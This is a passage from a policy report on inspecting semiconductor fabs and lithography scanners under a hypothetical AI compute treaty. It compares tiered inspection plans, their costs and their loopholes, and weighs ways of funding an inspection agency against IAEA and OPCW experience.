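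Masks alone may not reveal a conversion. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the finest transistor structures in its N+3 process, at a pitch of 32 nm, by printing lines at a pitch of 128 nm and quadrupling their number. An inspector who saw only the mask for the printed lines could mistake it for part of a much older process. New etching and film-coating machines, or a cross-section of a finished wafer, would be better evidence, but a cross-section would also reveal many of the fab's secrets.

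In the light tier, inspectors visit rarely, mainly to check the list of scanners. A site that secretly acquired an immersion scanner would have only a 5% chance of a visit in any year, so the agency would depend on sales and service records to find the scanner.

### Hard cases

Suppose a country has 30 immersion scanners, three at each of ten mature fabs. No single fab looks important, but three scanners could print about 5,800 N+3 wafers a month, similar to what Hua Hong is expected to reach. Exempting sites with only a few immersion scanners would therefore create a serious loophole. Any exemption should have a national limit, as in the IAEA's model agreement, and for immersion scanners that limit should be zero.

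Spreading the machines out does make them harder to divert together. If the government moved all 30 to a secret fab, every one of the ten sites would have scanners missing. With four random visits a year to each site, inspectors would have a 97% chance of visiting at least one of those sites within a month, but only a 29% chance of visiting the right site if the government took three machines from a single fab.

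A legacy fab that buys one immersion scanner should move to the intermediate tier when it places the order, so that inspectors can record the site before the machine arrives. This would take about 10 PDI a year, or €48,000 at the cost per field day used earlier, which is trivial compared with the price of a new scanner, about $90 million. If the fab bought an EUV scanner, it would move straight to the full tier.

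A scanner's age is a poor reason to inspect it less, because older scanners can be resold. Patel and colleagues say that ASML's older NXT:1980 immersion scanners can make 7 nm-class logic. They also warn that Japan and the Netherlands do not control re-exports, so restricted tools can reach China through another country. Under a treaty, the buyer and seller should both report a sale before the scanner moves, and the seller's site should keep its inspection tier until inspectors have seen the scanner at its new location. For legacy tools, checking that the two reports match should be enough.

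Legacy tools also help make advanced chips, because a chip's upper layers are much coarser than its lower ones. The table compares the pitches that Ahmad and Wagner measured in N+3 with what each type of scanner can print.

| Metal layers, from the bottom | Pitch | Simplest suitable scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 nm | Immersion, with quadrupling |
| 2–4 | 38–44 nm | Immersion, with doubling |
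| 5–7 | 80–82 nm | Immersion, one exposure |
| 8–12 | 128–148 nm | The best dry DUV tools |
| 13–14 | 1,920–4,600 nm | i-line |

Legacy tools could therefore print half of the 14 metal layers. Inspecting them everywhere still wouldn't be worthwhile, because thousands of other machines, or an immersion scanner with spare capacity, could do the same work. At a full-tier site, however, the legacy tools' logs would help inspectors check production. Every finished N+3 wafer needs the two coarsest layers, so the number of exposures on the i-line tools gives a separate estimate of how many wafers the fab made.

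New technology could eventually undermine the light tier. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*, describes a company that hopes to make the equivalent of 5 nm chips without EUV by 2029, using extremely thin semiconductors on 200 mm wafers. The plan may well fail, but if it worked, a country's most important fab could look like one of its least important. The agency should review its criteria about every two years and move a research line up a tier if its results would help others make advanced chips sooner.

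### The political objection

Any set of tiers will affect some countries more than others. A full tier limited to EUV sites would fall mainly on Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would include no sites in China. Including fabs that make advanced logic or HBM with immersion tools would add about 15 sites, nearly all of them Chinese. China could then reasonably complain that it faced the strictest inspections for using older machines after export controls had denied it the newer ones.

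The IAEA answers similar complaints by saying that technical criteria allow it to "differentiate between States without discrimination". Likewise, a fab in Arizona and one in Shanghai would get the same inspection package if they could make the same chips. Under these tiers, about 15 of the 35 full-tier sites would be in China and about 20 elsewhere, so neither side could easily claim to be the only target.

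This is a good reply, but the IAEA's record weakens it. Around 2012, Russia led objections that judging each country as a whole would let politics influence inspections, and the agency had to explain its method at length. It has since standardised the method further and consulted 25 members of its board about the changes. But so far it has applied the new version only to countries where it had already concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has yet to assess how the method would work in the recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China.

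Governments can also choose neutral criteria for their effect on a particular country. Moving the threshold from 7 nm to 5 nm, for example, would remove most of the Chinese logic fabs from the full tier. Governments should therefore agree on the criteria before anyone assigns sites to tiers, and the agency should publish the reasons for each threshold. The agency could reduce the number of visits within a tier for countries with a long record of accurate declarations, but a site should move down a tier only when its equipment or production changes.

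## Estimates for the whole scanner fleet

Inspecting the world's scanners in three tiers would take about 4,300 person-days of inspection (PDI) and cost about €96 million a year, including a tenth of the start-up cost. Treating every 300 mm fab like an enrichment plant would cost nearly seven times as much. Visiting fabs as rarely as the OPCW visits chemical plants would cost about €7 million, but inspectors would almost never catch a scanner being misused. The cost depends most on how quickly inspectors must catch a forbidden production run, and the number of legacy tools hardly affects it.

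### Baker's calculation for AI chips

The closest published calculation is for AI chips. In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker uses three measures to compare the burden of inspecting these chips with the IAEA's work.

| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | 100–1,000 large data centres to visit, plus a small number of fabs |
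| Items examined a year | 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 |
| World output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The IAEA's 165,000 items are 25,000 seals and an estimated 140,000 items in annual inventory checks. For chips, Baker uses a sampling formula in which N is the number of chips in the world, M is the number a violation would need, and p is the desired chance of detection:

items to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

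To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation among 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 chips if the violation needed 100,000, and 580,000 if it needed 10,000. Baker divides the number of items by world output, reasoning that a world with far more chips would also be richer. Baker concludes that direct inspection costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, defined as less than ten times as large.

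The 2.5 billion chip figure is deliberately high. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. With that count, Baker's formula requires only about 460 to 4,650 examinations. Both calculations assume the missing chips are spread at random, so they have the same weakness as any sample that ignores sites.

Baker also assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's production without stopping it, for example by monitoring what enters and leaves the machines, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. Based on the estimates of what inspections cost a fab, heavy inspection of 20 EUV fabs and 15 advanced immersion fabs would cost their owners $120 million to $515 million a year. That is at most 0.0004% of world output, assuming output of $120 trillion. If all 35 fabs had to stop for two days a year, the loss would be about $2.1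 billion, or 0.002%, the same share that Baker estimates for nuclear plants. Chipmakers would object strongly, even though the effect on the world economy would be very small.

### Later estimates

Later work has mostly assessed whether inspections are feasible, without estimating how many days they would take. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes fab inspections among ten methods, to establish how many chips a plant makes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but labour-intensive. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find fab inspections in only three.

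Grunewald gives the most detailed later figure in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which proposes that private auditors check exported chips for the US government. For every million AI chips, about 70 inspections a month would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

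That is about $3,000 per inspection, roughly a twentieth of the IAEA's average cost per field activity. It is lower because an auditor who counts servers does much less than a nuclear inspector, and because it doesn't include the cost of an international headquarters. Grunewald would also have auditors check chipmaking tools. Since these tools are rarely smuggled, the auditors would mainly check who uses them and what for. At 0.005% of purchase price, auditing the world's EUV and immersion scanners would cost about $12 million a year. But that rate is for finding diverted chips, and checking what a scanner prints takes far more work.

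Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, works from the budgets of 20 international organisations rather than from inspections, and estimates that a body enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. That range is too wide to help much in choosing an inspection plan. Curl thinks politics would be a bigger obstacle than money.

### Three ways to inspect the fleet

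**Every 300 mm fab like an enrichment plant.** There are about 300 such fabs with equipment installed. A commercial enrichment plant takes 70 to 125 PDI a year, so 100 is a reasonable figure for each fab:

- 300 fabs × 100 PDI = 30,000 PDI
- 30,000 PDI × 1.6 field days per PDI = 48,000 field days
- 48,000 field days × €12,200 = €586 million

This estimate is 3.4 times the 14,000 field days that Nuclear Engineering International reported for the whole IAEA in 2023. Much of the effort would go to fabs that make power chips or sensors and have no immersion tools.

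It is also unclear what size of enrichment plant a fab should be compared with. In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) calculate that inspectors need 72 measurements a year at a plant with a capacity of 500 tonnes of separative work, but 1,284 at a 9,000-tonne plant. Accepting a 20% chance of detection instead of 50% would reduce the larger figure to 457. An allowance of 100 PDI could therefore be too low for a megafab and too high for a pilot line.

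**Three tiers.** This plan concentrates on fabs that have EUV scanners or already make advanced logic or memory for AI chips:

- Full inspection: 35 sites × 95 PDI = 3,325 PDI
- Intermediate: 65 sites × 14 PDI = 910 PDI
- Light: 750 sites × 0.1 PDI = 75 PDI
- Total: 4,310 PDI, or about 6,900 field days at the same 1.6 per PDI

At €12,200 a field day, the total is €84 million. The ratio of 1.6 field days per inspection day is less reliable here than at an enrichment plant, because most of the visits last only one day. Inspectors would need about 10,900 field days if they made a separate trip for each visit, with a day of travel each way, but only 4,300 if they all lived near the fabs.

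The plan includes about 1,520 random visits a year. According to Grunewald, the US export control agency makes a similar number of end-use checks each year, about 1,500, for all the goods it controls. Governments accepted far fewer inspections under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues note that it involved hundreds of inspections over its first few years.

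The earlier estimate applied the OPCW's inspection rates to the same 850 sites and came to 46 visits and about 620 inspector-days a year. The table counts the inspector-days as field days.

| | 300 mm fabs as enrichment plants | Three tiers | OPCW rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDI a year | 30,000 | 4,310 | Not available |
| Field days a year | 48,000 | 6,900 | 620 |
| Inspectors | 1,330 | 190 | 18 |
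| Running cost a year | €586 million | €84 million | €5.8 million |
| Start-up cost | €614 million | €122 million | €9 million |
| **Yearly cost with a tenth of start-up** | **€647 million** | **€96 million** | **€7 million** |
| Largest supported saving | €37 million | €5 million | None |
| **Yearly cost after savings** | **€610 million** | **€91 million** | **€7 million** |

The first two columns assume 36 field days per inspector a year, the IAEA's average, and the third assumes 34, the OPCW's average. At 80 field days, the first two estimates would fall to 600 and 86 inspectors.

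### Start-up costs and savings

The start-up costs are the least certain figures in the table. For the tiered plan, they consist of:

- €48 million for fixed equipment, assuming €1 million at each full-inspection site and €200,000, the IAEA's average per location, at each intermediate site
- €38 million to pay 190 inspectors for a year before they are fully productive
- €6 million for a first detailed visit to those 100 sites, at about 19 inspector-days each
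- €30 million for offices and data systems, which is a guess

The enrichment-style plan uses the same method, with €1 million of equipment at every fab. The OPCW-style plan needs no fixed equipment, and its start-up cost includes a guess of €5 million for offices and data systems.

A first visit to each of the 750 legacy sites would take another 6,200 inspector-days and cost about €19 million. That is almost as much fieldwork as a normal year of the tiered plan, so the agency would probably have to spread the visits over several years or rely on declarations at first.

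Hiring inspectors could delay the plan more than raising money. At 25 recruits a year, the upper end of the IAEA's recent rate, it would take almost eight years to hire 190 inspectors and more than 50 years to hire 1,330.

Vendor staff, remote monitoring and lighter rules could together cut inspection days by about 26%, but the yearly cost by only about 6%. If ASML's engineers replaced 60% of the random visits to intermediate sites, they would save about 310 PDI. If remote monitoring and lighter rules then cut the remaining work by 20%, the total saving would be about 1,100 PDI. Each field day avoided saves only about €3,000, because headquarters costs remain, so the yearly cost would fall by €5 million.

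Even that is optimistic, because a 5% cut is more realistic at the full-inspection sites, where inspectors check what scanners print. A 5% cut there would reduce the overall saving to about €3 million. The €37 million saving for the enrichment-style plan assumes the same 20% cut and that vendors take on 60% of the visits that check the fab's layout.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input of the tiered plan at a time and ranks the inputs by how far they move the yearly cost.

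| Input | Used in the plan | Range tried | Change in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the forbidden run inspectors must catch | 30 days | 60 to 7 days | −€25 million to +€164 million |
| What inspectors check at EUV and immersion sites | Presence, alteration and use | Presence only, four visits a year | −€67 million |
| Scanners examined each year at a full-inspection site | 19 | None, or 72 at EUV sites | −€17 million to +€28 million |
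| Cost of a field day | €12,200 | €9,300 to €15,600 | −€20 million to +€23 million |
| Number of full-inspection sites | 35 | 25 to 50 | −€16 million to +€24 million |
| Chance of catching a 30-day run | 95% | 50% | −€36 million |
| Field days per PDI | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 | −€8 million to +€12 million |
| Equipment at a full-inspection site | €1 million | €0.2 million to €3 million | −€3 million to +€7 million |
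| Legacy sites visited each year | 5% | None to 20% | −€1 million to +€4 million |
| Savings from monitoring and vendors | None | The largest supported | −€5 million |

The top row overstates the risk of high costs. Catching a seven-day run with 95% confidence would take 155 random visits a year to each full-inspection site, but no sensible agency would pay for that many trips. Two resident inspectors could spend about as many days in the fab for €600,000 a year. Placing a pair at all 35 sites would cost €21 million, compared with about €12 million in direct costs for the random visits they would replace. Residents would also send more findings to headquarters, adding an unknown cost that is probably far less than €164 million.

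The second row depends on what governments want the treaty to do. If inspectors only had to confirm that scanners were still in place, the running cost would fall from €84 million to about €17 million. Local auditors could make the same roughly 440 visits for $1.3 million, at Grunewald's price of about $3,000 per visit, although a rival government might not trust them.

Cheap presence checks can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro hid the smuggling of servers to China by showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. A convincing replica of an EUV scanner would be much harder to build, but inspectors should still check that the machine works.

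The third row partly reflects an omission in the plan. The plan's allowance of 25 PDI for specialist examinations covers about 19 scanners, but an EUV site may also have 17 or more immersion scanners. Examining those too would add about €9 million a year across the 20 EUV sites. By 2031, if all the projected fleet growth were at existing sites, each EUV site could have about 72 EUV and immersion scanners combined. The agency could limit the cost by examining a random sample of the scanners.

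The size of the legacy fleet is the least certain part of the industry count, but it has almost no effect on the total cost. The light tier costs about €1.5 million a year, so twice as many legacy sites would raise the total by less than 2%.

Errors in several inputs would compound. With 50 full-inspection sites and a cost of €15,600 per field day, the running cost would rise by €54 million, while the increases from each change alone add up to €47 million.

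### Why the estimates differ

The first two plans allow for about the same effort at an important site, although one figure comes from IAEA practice and the other mainly from sampling theory. The IAEA and the OPCW also spend similar amounts per day.

The sevenfold gap between the first two plans arises almost entirely because one gives this level of attention to 300 sites and the other to 35. Those 35 sites account for 77% of the inspection days in the tiered plan. Governments could therefore save more by agreeing on which fabs need the most attention than by making each inspection more efficient.

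The tiered plan requires about 33 times as many visits as the OPCW-style plan, but each visit is about a third as long, so it needs 11 times as many field days. The extra days raise the chance of catching a month-long forbidden run at an advanced immersion fab from about 1.5% to 95%.

All three plans would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's inspections, so they pass Baker's test. If each 300 mm fab received the 23 visits a year in the IAEA's 1985 plan, inspectors would make 6,900 visits a year, 2.4 times the IAEA's 2,900. Baker's second measure, the number of items examined, is less useful for scanners because a specialist may need eight hours to examine one properly. Reading every scanner's serial number once a year would involve only 5% as many items as the IAEA examines.

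### Undeclared fabs and data centres

These totals leave out the search for undeclared fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if dangerous AI systems come to need fewer or simpler chips, although secret fabs would still be easier to find than secret data centres.

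Much of the cost of searching for undeclared sites would probably fall on national intelligence agencies. Baker examines four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. A compute agency would need analysts, satellite images and the right to visit suspect sites, but it could not replace the intelligence agencies.

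The estimates also exclude data centres, which could require many more visits than fabs. Applying Grunewald's rate to 20.2 million AI chips gives about 17,000 inspections a year, costing roughly $50 million. These inspections would check only chips whose location is known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, using public sources to look for large facilities, had located data centres housing only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips.

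## Paying for inspections: the record of dues, fees and levies

A yearly fee of about €46,000 on each EUV and immersion scanner would cover the €96 million cost of the tiered plan. Chipmakers could easily afford the fee, and it would probably be more reliable than government dues. The United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement would need most, are the IAEA's largest contributors, and both have been paying late.

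### How the IAEA's budget stopped growing

The IAEA grew quickly in the 1970s, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged many countries to accept safeguards. Its largest contributors began to worry about the cost and consulted one another through the Geneva Group, an informal club of mostly Western governments. In 1985 the group called for "zero real growth", a budget that rises only with inflation. The IAEA's member states have since agreed to exceed that limit only a few times, usually after an event such as the Chernobyl accident.

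The Geneva Group later moved to zero nominal growth, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an article from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts. This policy keeps the budget the same in cash, so it buys less each year. Members refused to cover rising prices in 2026 and 2027, which took €51 million out of the proposed budget for those years. The IAEA found savings of €4.4 million, less than a tenth of that.

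At 3.8% inflation, five years of flat budgets would reduce the IAEA's purchasing power by 17%. A compute agency whose budget stayed flat would also have more to inspect, because the number of EUV and immersion scanners could rise from about 2,100 to 3,650 by 2031. If it did, the agency's real budget per scanner would fall by more than half.

The IAEA's members informally agree that verification and technical aid should stay in balance, which also holds down spending on inspections. Many developing countries value the agency mainly for its help with medicine, farming and nuclear power. In 2026 verification gets €171.4 million from the regular budget, and the aid programme expects €129.1 million, mostly from a separate fund. Governments that want more inspections may therefore have to pay for more aid as well. A compute agency could face a similar demand if countries joined in return for access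 to AI chips.

Voluntary contributions fill some of the gaps in the IAEA's regular budget. The agency's plan for 2026 includes €159.4 million of operating work that the regular budget doesn't cover. Donors can pay for cameras or training, but not for routine inspections, so their money doesn't add inspectors to the regular rota.

This leaves little slack, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran showed. To verify the deal, the IAEA set up an office of more than 250 staff. Most came from other parts of the safeguards department, which did not get permanent replacements. The tiered plan for scanners needs only about 190 inspectors, so a crisis in one country could easily take up most of a compute agency's staff.

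### Unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA sets dues using the United Nations' scale, which is based mainly on national income. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives the largest payer, the United States, a base rate of 25%. The IAEA multiplies other countries' UN rates by about 0.96, which puts China's base rate at about 19%. Richer members pay somewhat more than their base rate towards safeguards because some poorer members still get a discount.

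Payment is due by 1 January or within 30 days of the request, whichever is later. Even in good years, the United States usually pays much later, because its financial year starts in October and it has long paid each year's dues from the following year's budget.

| Date | Agency | Position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | IAEA | About €220 million missing from a €650 million budget |
| End of 2025 | IAEA | €124.2 million in dues unpaid |
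| June 2026 | IAEA | Enough cash to operate until mid-August |
| November 2026 | OPCW | A quarter of an €83 million budget missing |

The 2023 figure comes from draft documents described in The Japan Times (2023), which named the United States and China as the biggest debtors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying he would soon be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights". Members then paid, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

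Grossi warned the board of another serious cash shortage in November 2025, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Member states still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's assessment, and the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) calls the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. The IAEA still spent 99.8% of its regular budget that year, so the unpaid dues ran down its cash but didn't stop its work.

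EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) records that by June 2026 more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid that year's dues. Grossi told the same board meeting that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. In September APLN described the crisis as ongoing. The agency was still operating in November, when it reported to its board on Iran, so some money must have arrived or some spending must have stopped.

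The OPCW's position is worse. In late November 2026 it was about €21 million short, mostly because of the United States, and its director-general told staff that the largest payer had not paid its 2026 dues in full, Deutsch reported. A pause in operations was already planned for December, and Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that operations could stop from 1 January. At the UN rate of 22%, a full year's US dues would be about €18 million, so US non-payment alone could account for nearly the whole gap.

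Governments also fall behind on payments to international bodies other than verification agencies. Peacekeeping operations were owed $3.5 billion at the end of April 2026 and had begun to cut spending by 15%, according to United Nations (2026). A separate compute agency would compete for money from the same foreign ministries.

### The two largest payers

The United States and China together provide about 45% of the IAEA's budget, and APLN says both have increasingly failed to pay on time. An AI agreement would probably need both countries, since the United States designs most of the world's AI chips and China is its main rival. A compute agency that copied the IAEA's scale of contributions would depend on these two governments for almost half its income.

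China and the United States have different payment records, at least at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which publishes each country's payments. China had paid in full by the end of 2025, while the United States still owed all of that year's dues and some from earlier years, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025). FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that by 31 August 2026 China had paid all of the euro part of its 2026 dues and about 60% of the dollar part, while the United States had paid nothing that year. If China pays other organizations on a similar schedule, its late payments cause a shortage within the year, whereas American arrears can build up over several years.

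Some American arrears are deliberate. Congress has at times withheld money from UN activities it opposed or tied payment to reforms (Congressional Research Service, 2026). American conditions for paying UN dues include limiting China's payments to a discretionary fund in the secretary-general's office (*US Won't Pay UN Dues Unless China Cuts Contributions*). In a scanner treaty, the United States or China could likewise withhold its dues or attach conditions to them, to put pressure on the other or to slow inspections of its own fabs.

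The IAEA has nevertheless been treated better than most. In a spending plan for its 2025 dues, the US government intended to pay all of the $33 million it still owed the IAEA and the $21 million it owed the OPCW, but none of the $270 million it owed the UN's regular budget. This preference now looks weaker. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported funding limits on two agencies, even though the State Department had said that they directly advance American security. The United States has also stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

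The penalty for not paying is weak. A member loses its vote once its arrears equal its dues for the previous two years, and the other members can let it keep voting if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control (IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l’AIEA* (2025) quotes the rule). With dues set at 25% of the IAEA's annual budget, the United States could owe nearly €220 million, half that budget, and keep its vote.

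### Fees from operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges a little over $300 an hour for inspections and licence reviews, plus an annual fee of about $5 million for each working power reactor. A reactor can't run without a licence, so its owner has a strong reason to pay.

Charging fees to the companies it regulates gives the NRC only limited independence. Congress still approves the NRC's budget every year, and the fees go to the Treasury. Reactor closures in the 2010s left fewer companies to share the NRC's fixed costs, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee after the industry complained. The companies that pay for a regulator will always want it to be cheaper, and some of them have influence over the legislature.

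A fab owner could afford a similar fee. At the tiered plan's average running cost, inspecting a full-tier site would cost about €1.9 million a year, or 0.014% of an EUV fab's estimated revenue. An intermediate site would cost about €270,000 a year, and a legacy site about €2,000, which is barely enough to justify billing.

The agency should charge by the scanner instead of by the visit. Hourly billing gives the operator a reason to argue about every inspection and the agency a reason to prolong it. But at a flat €46,000 per scanner, an average site with 17 immersion scanners would pay about €780,000, nearly three times what an intermediate inspection costs. Charging about €102,000 for an EUV scanner and €34,000 for an immersion scanner would raise the same total and bring each site's bill closer to the cost of inspecting it.

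Fees would also spread the funding across more countries. China has about 343 ASML immersion scanners, so its fabs would pay roughly 17% of the total raised by a flat fee per scanner. If the United States had a similar number of EUV and immersion scanners, fabs in the two countries would pay about a third of the total, compared with the two countries' 45% share under the IAEA's scale. Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN or the IAEA, could contribute through TSMC without anyone having to settle its legal status first.

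Fees would be hard to enforce because a compute agency couldn't revoke a fab's licence. The treaty could instead forbid companies to supply or service scanners whose owners hadn't paid, though this ban would become ineffective in China if local technicians took over servicing immersion scanners. A government could also order its fabs not to pay. Each government should therefore guarantee the fees of the fabs on its territory and owe any that they fail to pay.

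### Governments that pay for their own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each country to pay for destroying its own chemical weapons and for the OPCW's checks on that work. This rule is easy to defend because a larger stockpile takes more work to inspect. Inspection also cost little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the United States alone spent on destruction.

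The OPCW could bill for inspections only after doing them, and late reimbursements contributed to a cash crisis in the early 2000s. The convention also lets the OPCW's executive council make exceptions. When Syria joined in 2013 and said it couldn't pay, other governments covered the cost through trust funds. The reimbursements ended once the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, though the OPCW still had thousands of chemical plants to inspect.

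Scanners would provide steadier income because there is no plan to destroy them all. But this model would divide the bill very differently from UN dues. With about 15 full-tier and 20 intermediate sites, China would owe roughly €33 million a year, or 40% of the tiered plan's running cost. It would probably object, as it might to the tiers themselves. China would find a fee per scanner easier to accept, since the fee depends on the number of machines rather than how closely inspectors watch them.

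### Voluntary contributions

Voluntary funding can start quickly. The IAEA estimated that monitoring the Iran deal, together with Iran's Additional Protocol, would cost about €9.2 million a year. Donors paid for much of this, including €4.1 million in 2019. They could do so despite the ban on using voluntary money for routine inspections, because the deal required monitoring beyond Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement.

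The estimate understates the full cost. At the €200,000 per employee assumed earlier, 250 staff would cost about €50 million a year, more than five times the estimate. Most of them were already on the regular payroll, so the budget for other safeguards work in effect subsidised the deal. A new compute agency would have no existing staff to draw on.

Voluntary contributions can also give donors disproportionate influence and weaken an agency's neutral character, according to APLN. In 2024, the United States gave $11 billion in voluntary contributions across all UN organisations and China gave $265 million, Schaefer (2026) told the US House of Representatives. If these two main parties funded a compute agency in similar proportions, China could reasonably say that its rival was paying for the inspectors.

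### Reserves and endowments

Money paid in advance is the hardest to withhold. The IAEA used advance funding for its bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which countries could draw on if their normal fuel supply failed. Donors including the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and a private American foundation gave about $150 million, enough to buy the uranium and run the bank for about 20 years. The bank's costs are predictable, though, whereas an inspectorate may face unplanned costs when it has to respond to a crisis.

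An endowment would have to be much larger, because the agency would spend only the investment return. At 3% a year after inflation, an endowment of €3.2 billion would provide €96 million a year. That is only about 7% of ASML's expected sales for 2026, but governments that are reluctant to pay €100 million in dues are unlikely to provide 30 times as much at once.

A compute agency should keep its reserve in a trust that no single government can freeze. American nuclear operators paid into a federal fund for the disposal of their spent fuel from 1983 to 2014. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent disposal site for the fuel, because Congress must approve the spending and stopped funding the planned site in Nevada.

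An ordinary working reserve is more realistic than an endowment, but it has to be big enough to cover unpaid dues. The IAEA has proposed raising its reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, which the EU supports in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026). The reserve would then be about €37 million, less than a third of the dues unpaid for 2025.

### A levy on scanners or chips

A levy would take a small share of each sale. Raising €100 million would take about 0.23% of ASML's expected sales in 2026. If the levy covered only new EUV and immersion scanners, it would need to be about 0.4% of the price, or roughly €500,000 a machine. ASML can't meet demand, so it could probably add the levy to its prices. Chipmakers would then pass it on to the companies that buy chips, and those companies would pass it on to their own customers.

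Companies already fund an international body in a similar way. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, collect contributions directly from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Governments only have to report how much each company received. This has worked since the late 1970s, although some governments file their reports late or not at all. The United States has never joined, and in China the current fund covers only Hong Kong, so the model is untested in the two countries that matter most here.

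A levy on new scanners has three serious faults. Nearly all the income would come from ASML, so the Dutch government could stop it by ordering the company not to pay. The levy would also miss scanners made in China unless their makers paid too. Finally, income would rise and fall with sales, even though the amount of inspection work depends on how many machines are in use. If a treaty stopped new sales of EUV scanners, the agency would lose most of its income just as governments were relying on it to monitor existing machines.

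A levy on AI chips would have a broader base. Assuming companies sell five million chips a year at $30,000 each, a levy of about $22 a chip would pay for the tiered plan. But most of the money would come from a few American chip designers, which the US government could order not to pay. The agency would also earn more when the world made more AI chips, which would be an awkward incentive if its purpose is to limit them.

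### How the models compare

| Source of money | Stability | Influence of those who pay | Who could withhold it | Who finally bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government dues | Flat in cash, often late | High for the two largest payers | Any government or legislature | Taxpayers |
| Fee per scanner | Grows with the fleet | Moderate, spread over about 100 sites | A fab, or a government that forbids payment | Chip buyers |
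| Governments pay for their own sites | Steady while the sites exist | High for countries with many fabs | The government under inspection | Taxpayers |
| Voluntary contributions | Depends on donors each year | High | Any donor | Taxpayers in donor countries |
| Reserve or endowment | Steady until spent | Low once paid in | Nobody, if a trust holds it | Whoever paid first |
| Levy on new scanners | Follows sales | High for ASML | ASML or the Dutch government | Chip buyers |
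| Levy on AI chips | Follows sales | High for a few chip designers | Chip designers or their governments | AI companies and their customers |

A fee per scanner is the best option overall, but it would raise no money until the agency had a list of scanners and the right to charge for them, so it also needs a prepaid fund.

### Design rules for a compute agency

Governments should pay the start-up money, about €122 million for the tiered plan, into the trust before the treaty takes effect, and the treaty could make that payment a condition of entry into force. The United States and China would then have to pay while they still wanted the agreement, rather than after their first dispute with the inspectors.

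Fee income should rise automatically with the agency's costs and the number of scanners. Fees on new machines would then cover their inspections, and the agency wouldn't have to persuade its members every two years to pay for growth. Owners should pay for idle scanners too, since inspectors must still check that the machines are there. A fee does give owners a reason to leave machines off the list, but €46,000 a year is small compared with the value of a $90 million scanner and the penalties for hiding one.

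The reserve should be large enough to cover missed payments until the non-payers lose their votes. If two payers responsible for 45% of a running cost of €84 million both stopped paying, the agency would lose €38 million a year. Under the IAEA's rule they would lose their votes after two years, so the agency would need about €76 million. If they lost them after six months, it would need about €19 million. A reserve of one-twelfth of the budget, as the IAEA proposes for itself, would be only €7 million and would cover the shortfall for little more than two months.

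Inspections should continue in a country that hasn't paid, because suspending them would reward any government that wanted fewer visits. The agency should also decide in advance what to cut if money runs short. If 45% of its income were missing, dropping the light and intermediate tiers would not save enough, because the agency would have about €46 million left and the full tier alone costs about €65 million at the average rate.

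Voluntary contributions are best kept for equipment, training and research, with a limit on any one donor's share. Emergencies such as the Iran deal need a separate budget for extra staff, so that a crisis in one country doesn't pull inspectors from fabs elsewhere.

Governments may dislike these rules because they would lose a way to discipline the agency. American legislators in particular have withheld dues to demand reforms, and some UN bodies have needed those reforms. As a compromise, members could vote on a budget ceiling every few years, and the agency would collect fees automatically between votes. Members could still restrain a wasteful agency, but no single government could stop its inspections by missing a payment.
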